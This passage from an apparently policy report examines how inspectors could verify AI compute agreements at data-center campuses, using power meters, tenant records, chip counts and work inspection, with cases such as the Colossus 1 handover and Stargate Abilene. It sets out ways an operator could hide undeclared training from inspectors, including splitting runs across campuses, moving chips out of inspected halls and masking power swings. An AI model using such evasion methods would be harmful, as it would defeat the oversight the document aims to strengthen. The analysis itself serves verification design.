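A power meter at the boundary measures only how much power the site draws. The energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the numbers it multiplies and the format in which it stores them, so very different amounts of computing can produce the same reading.

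Kimpson and colleagues measured these variations on A100 chips and calculated the most hidden computing that a perfect meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, this limit was 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. It can exceed 100% because chips work faster in some formats than in others. With the strictest extra conditions, including rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that percentage also applied to the newer chips at Abilene, the limit there would be about 60,000 H100e, or three-quarters of the computing capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

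### Where to put the meters

The right position for the meter depends on what the inspector wants to know. A building feeder is the cable that supplies one building, and a rack row is a line of racks that share a supply.

| What the inspector wants to know | Where to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much energy the campus uses | Grid connection and all on-site generators, with ordinary meters | Supplies without a meter |
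| Whether a campus-wide training run is under way | Grid connection, with a fast meter, if no storage or generators mask the load | Smoothing and other periodic loads |
| Which building is training | Each building feeder, with a fast meter on the chips' side of any storage | Several users in one building |
| Which part of a building is training | Each rack row, with a fast meter | Storage inside the racks |
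| Whether a chip is doing its declared work | The chip's supply cables, or tamper-proof sensors in the chip | Access to every chip, or hardware that does not yet exist |
| How much computing took place | No single position is enough | Energy per operation varies |

Inspection becomes more intrusive as the meters move closer to the chips. Abilene has two substations and one yard of turbines, so a handful of meters could cover the whole supply. Eight more would cover the individual buildings, if each has a single feeder. Each building would hold about 700 Nvidia racks of 72 chips. With ten racks to a row, the campus would need about 560 meters to cover every row and about 400,000 probes to cover every chip.

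For an agreement on very large training runs, metering each building's feeder looks like the best compromise. Power swings are a much larger part of the load there than at the grid connection, and the meter works whether the power comes from the utility or from turbines. Meters with synchronised clocks might also show whether several buildings were working on one run, since their power would rise and fall together. Smoothing equipment inside the buildings would still hide these swings. A feeder meter also wouldn't identify the user, because different companies can run training in the same building at different times with much the same power pattern.

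## Colossus 1 changes hands: reallocation that imagery did not show

A whole campus can change users without any visible work on the site. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to take over all the computing at Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data center. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, kept ownership of the chips.

### What the companies announced

Anthropic and SpaceXAI announced the deal on 6 May. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it covers all of Colossus 1's computing capacity and gives Anthropic more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gives the same number of chips and lists the types as H100, H200 and GB200. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), Ami Vora, Anthropic's head of product,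 told developers about the deal at a conference in San Francisco the same day.

SpaceX's S-1 filing had made some of the terms public by 20 May. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes them. The agreements cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic pays a lower fee in May and June while its capacity increases, then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

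Epoch AI compared satellite images of Colossus 1 from 11 February and 15 June and found no major changes, though solar panels had appeared next to the building. Epoch AI took the handover date from the announcement and assumes that Anthropic started using the site by 1 June. Because the S-1 describes a gradual increase through June, the second image may show the site partway through the handover. A later image would probably look much the same, since the deal didn't call for new chips, buildings or cooling at Colossus 1.

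Epoch AI's records also show how easily a register can lose this kind of change. Its table of sites by date lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the rows for 2024, when xAI was running it, because the user column contains only the current user. A treaty register would need a start and end date for every user.

The deal is an example of internal reallocation, which changes who uses the chips inside a boundary, what they use them for, or which hall the chips are in, but leaves the boundary unchanged. The owner can also replace chips, and one job can spread over several campuses.

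### A new user

Outsiders usually learn about a data center's new user from the companies involved. Both companies had reasons to disclose the Colossus 1 deal. Anthropic was raising its customers' usage limits and wanted to explain how it could do so, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and told investors about a very large customer. A private company renting from another private company might have neither reason to disclose the arrangement.

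Companies that name their users may still not disclose how much computing power each one has. Based on announcements and the S-1, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as users of Colossus 2. Anthropic's monthly payment covers both Memphis sites, so it doesn't reveal Anthropic's share of Colossus 2. With Epoch AI's August estimates, Anthropic could have had from 276,000 H100e, if it used only Colossus 1, to almost 1.4 million, if it also used all of Colossus 2. Neither extreme is realistic, but an agreement that limited each company's computing would need a much narrower range.

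For some large sites, the user isn't public. Epoch AI's table lists no owner or user for DayOne Nusajaya, a data center with about as much computing capacity as Colossus 1.

The user can also change again quickly. According to Willison, Musk posted that SpaceX reserved the right to take the capacity back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. With 90 days' notice, a site could have one user in January, another in May and the first again in September, and a yearly declaration might omit the second user.

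### A new task

SpaceXAI seems to have moved its training from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 before it leased out Colossus 1. Musk gave the move as his reason for being willing to lease the site, but he did not say when it happened. The S-1 supports part of his account, since it mentions that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2. The public might not have heard about the move if Musk had not had a lease to explain.

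Anthropic wants the capacity to serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which suggests it will use the cluster for inference. But its announcement doesn't rule out training, and SpaceXAI advertises the cluster for training, fine-tuning and inference.

Anthropic's product changes are weak evidence of how the chips in Memphis were being used. On the day of the announcement, the company doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding tool on most paid plans, which requires more inference. But it attributed the increase to its other computing deals as well as Colossus 1, and it raised the limits before most of the Colossus 1 capacity could have been available.

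A fast power meter might detect a large training run if nothing smooths the load. MIRI's informal *Summary* of its own *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions network traffic as another sign, because large-scale training needs fast connections between groups of chips. On a single campus, that traffic stays on the site's own cables, so an inspector would have to go inside to measure it.

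A change of task is also hard to define. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the jobs that now make up training. In synthetic data generation, a finished model produces material for training another one, so the chips are running inference as part of a training project. Two honest operators could declare this work differently unless the agreement specified which category to use.

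### Chips moved or replaced

New chips sometimes leave traces outdoors because they may need more power or different cooling, but changes to the cooling can also mislead an analyst. In September 2025, xAI was removing air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 and adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored it from 7 November, when it assumed that a new substation was supplying the building. Its timeline doesn't mention any chips leaving or returning, so the drop probably reflected only the change of cooling equipment. The estimate didn't change when every chip at Colossus 1 got a new user.

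Purchase and delivery records are better evidence of new chips than images are, but they don't help when an operator moves chips between halls on the same campus. At Microsoft's newest sites, a rack holds up to 72 chips and uses about 140 kilowatts, and a row of racks uses up to 1,360 kilowatts. Moving ten such rows from one building to another would transfer about 7,000 chips and 13.6 megawatts of load. The first building's meter reading would fall by 13.6 megawatts and the second's would rise by the same amount, while the campus total would stay the same.

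A move between buildings can matter to an inspector even if it leaves the total unchanged. If one building was under inspection and the other housed exempt work, the operator could use the move to take 7,000 chips out of the inspectors' sight.

### One job on several campuses

GeekWire reported in November 2025 that Microsoft said it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to operate as a unified system. The sites are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*.

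Microsoft's own account is less definite about what was already running. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft general manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The article describes the two sites as directly connected, but uses the future tense for what the network "will connect". It says operations in Atlanta began in October 2025 and gives no date for Wisconsin.

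Epoch AI's table shows no computing capacity at the Wisconsin site on 28 January 2026 and the first capacity, about 450,000 H100e, on 16 April, so a training run across both Fairwater sites was probably impossible when Microsoft announced the link. The Atlanta site could have worked with older Microsoft supercomputers on the same network. Since April, both campuses have had enough chips for a joint run, but Microsoft's articles date from 2025, so they aren't evidence that one has taken place.

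Distance is a small obstacle. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers 700 miles in about 6 milliseconds, a tiny part of a one-second training step. Sending enough data in that time is harder. Microsoft has added 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber to do this, and says it spreads the work because land and power are easier to find at several locations than at one.

Unlike the other changes, a job spread across campuses sends data across the campus boundary. An inspector could also measure how much data passes through the fiber, even if Microsoft encrypts the content. Heavy traffic would justify asking Microsoft about it, but it might come from copying stored data. Finding the cables would take some cooperation, because Microsoft repurposed some fiber it had bought years ago, and that part would involve no recent construction to photograph.

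Fast power meters at both ends could also show whether the two loads rose and fell together. But Microsoft is working to smooth out these swings before they reach the grid. It has developed software that adds work in quiet moments, chips that limit their own power, and on-site energy storage.

Splitting a job between campuses can also get around an agreement that limits the size of a training run. If each campus contributed half the operations, inspectors who kept separate accounts for Wisconsin and Atlanta could record two runs below the limit instead of one above it. Each site's declaration would have to identify the job so that inspectors could add the parts together. They would also have to know who was running it, since Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of each campus.

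### Twelve days in one building

Stargate Abilene shows how much computing a campus can reallocate internally. Each of its eight buildings has about 127,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose an agreement requires approval for any training run above 10^26 operations, and OpenAI is using the whole campus for inference. It then switches one building to an undeclared training run. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, the run takes:

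127,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 = about 1.005 × 10^20 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.005 × 10^20) = about 995,000 seconds, or 11.5 days

This assumes that all the work uses 8-bit arithmetic. The run would take about 23 days in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about half as fast. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the 8-bit run would take a little over 15 days. On the original assumptions, all of Colossus 1 could do the same work in just over five days.

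If the building's chips were already busy and the other seven buildings continued as before, the campus's total power draw might not change, or it might rise slightly because training often keeps chips busier than inference. If the building's average load rose from 70% to 85% of its 147 MW maximum, the increase would be 22 MW. That is less than 3% of the campus's typical draw, and a few hot days or a busy week for ChatGPT could cause the same increase.

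Satellite images would be unlikely to reveal the training, because the same cooling plant would run before, during and after it. Epoch AI's images of Colossus 1 from February and June were 124 days apart, long enough for ten such training runs in a row.

A fast meter on the building's own feeder would have a better chance, but the inspector would still have to ask OpenAI what the run was for and how large it was.

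### The case against the campus

An arms control expert could reasonably conclude from this example that the campus is the wrong accounting unit. A nuclear material balance area is useful because anyone who diverts material has to move it across the boundary or leave a gap in the stock inside. The twelve-day run involves neither, since every chip is still in place and the meter reading is normal.

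Closer monitoring of the boundary could make the problem worse by pushing cheats towards undeclared work at declared sites or, as MIRI warns, towards training spread over many smaller sites. MIRI would rather track chips than data centers, partly because many data centers don't train AI and few companies can make the chips.

The objection is strong against a system that inspects nothing inside the campus, but it is a weaker argument for counting individual chips instead of campuses. A chip registry would have listed the same 220,000 serial numbers at Colossus 1 in April and in June, with the same address and owner, so it would not have shown Anthropic's arrival any more than the satellite imagery did. It also would not show the undeclared run at Abilene unless the chips recorded their workloads.

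Any unit that describes only what a party holds has this weakness, whether it is a campus, a rack or a chip. The agreement therefore needs separate accounts of the equipment and of its use, as in the declarations that Baker and colleagues propose.

### Smaller accounts inside the boundary

The campus can still serve as an outer boundary if inspectors keep smaller accounts inside it. They could record power for each building, computing time for each tenant and the number of chips in each hall, and inspect a sample of the work. The smaller accounts would have to add up to the total for the campus:

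power supplied to the campus = sum of the building meters + shared equipment + losses

chip-hours available = sum of the tenants' chip-hours + idle and repair time

Colossus 1's 220,000 chips provided about 164 million chip-hours over the 31 days of May 2026. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that Anthropic took over the whole site at the start of 16 May. The tenant account would then have listed 79 million chip-hours for SpaceXAI, including any idle time, and 85 million for Anthropic. The real handover was probably gradual, but the account would have recorded it day by day.

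The outer boundary matters because the inner accounts could all be accurate and still leave out an undeclared hall. Inspectors could find the missing hall by comparing the building meters with the total supply, including any turbines. At Abilene, a hidden building like the others would add about 147 MW at full load, which no meter error could explain. A small cluster would be harder to find, because a 1% error in the full-load reading is about 12 MW, enough for roughly 4,000 B200 chips and their cooling. Baker and colleagues would count a cluster of that size as large-scale.

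Each account would record some kinds of reallocation and miss others.

| Change | Building meters | Tenant records | Chip counts | Inspection of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | No | Yes | No | Only if the logs name the user |
| New task | Sometimes, with fast meters | Only if they list jobs | No | Yes |
| Chips moved or replaced | Sometimes | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| One job on several campuses | Sometimes, with fast meters at each site | Only if they identify the job | No | Yes, with access to all the sites |

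Of the four accounts, only tenant records would reliably have shown the handover at Colossus 1, and only inspection of the work would settle whether the Abilene building had exceeded the limit. Building meters and chip counts are easier to set up, but they are mainly useful for making sure that the other two cover all the equipment.

### What each account would cost

**Building meters** require the least access. Inspectors would need to enter the electrical rooms to install them and return to check for cables that bypass them. Slow readings would show how busy each building was. A rival could also use fast readings to learn when a company had started or finished a large training run. The basic technology is ordinary, and European operators already have to report the energy their computing equipment uses. Using fast facility meters to detect training is much less mature, since Kimpson and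 colleagues tested it only on simulated sites.

Tenant records should already exist in some form, because a landlord that charges $1.25 billion a month needs to know what it has supplied. Inspectors would need access to contracts and to the software that assigns chips to customers. These records would reveal how much capacity each company had, and perhaps when it was preparing a new model. Anthropic already has to reveal some of this information to a competitor, because its landlord at Colossus 1 also develops AI models.

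The named tenant may not be the final user. Epoch AI's table lists Microsoft as the user of a site called Helios, where the cloud company CoreWeave owns the chips. Microsoft also sells computing capacity to other companies, and Anthropic's announcement mentions $30 billion of such capacity from Microsoft. If Microsoft assigned Anthropic some chips at Helios, CoreWeave's records might still show only Microsoft. The inspector would have to trace the contracts to the company running its work on the chips.

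It may also be unclear who is responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report violations by their customers, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. The rule would be fair only if the provider could see enough of the customer's work to notice a violation. At Colossus 1, Anthropic would have to show its work to SpaceXAI, a competitor, or give inspectors access that SpaceXAI didn't have.

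Inspectors have to enter the data halls to count chips. MIRI thinks they could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately, with existing technology. The inspectors would also see the chip models and the layout of the halls. Baker and colleagues consider information about ownership less sensitive than information about use, because a competitor can't do much with it. An enemy could use ownership information to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

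A count would also resolve small discrepancies in the published figures. Epoch AI had tallied 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 from earlier reports, while both companies now say "over 220,000". The difference may only be rounding, but an inspector could not ignore a gap of 10,000 chips.

**Inspecting the work** is the most intrusive method. MIRI describes a system in which data centers keep logs of what the chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work on hardware that both sides trust. The logs could expose a company's code, training data and model weights, which are its most valuable secrets.

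*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to limit the exposure. Simple devices on the network cables would record the traffic between servers. The company would keep the recordings on site and give inspectors only their digital fingerprints. Later, the inspectors would pick fingerprints at random, and the company would have to run the matching recordings through an isolated system that returned only an agreed result, such as whether the work complied with the rules. An altered recording would no longer match its fingerprint.

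This would protect the data but require tight physical control. The draft calls for constant monitoring of the perimeter, the monitoring cables, everyone who enters, and every device they touch. It aims to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Epoch AI puts the total capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, so even the lower target could mean spending on the order of $100 million at the site.

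The same draft argues that totals, such as the amount of training or its share of all computing, are not enough to verify many of the rules that states might want. For example, an agreement might allow a company to run only approved models. Perfect power and chip-hour accounts would show that the company had run something for the declared time, but not which model. The totals would be much more useful for an agreement that limits only the size of training runs.

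Baker and colleagues describe a pilot of some of the components, in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology, to run confidential safety evaluations using security features in AI chips. The pilot tested whether outsiders could evaluate a model without exposing confidential information, which is only one part of inspecting a data center. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the other technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers. It is unclear whether anyone has checked a declaration by combining building meter readings, tenant records and chip counts at an AI data center.

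Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner because they need little new technology. Employees at SpaceXAI and Anthropic must have known about the handover at Colossus 1, and an inspector who could question them privately might have learned of it quickly. Baker and colleagues are less sure this would work against a government determined to cheat, because it could choose a small, loyal staff and train them to lie.
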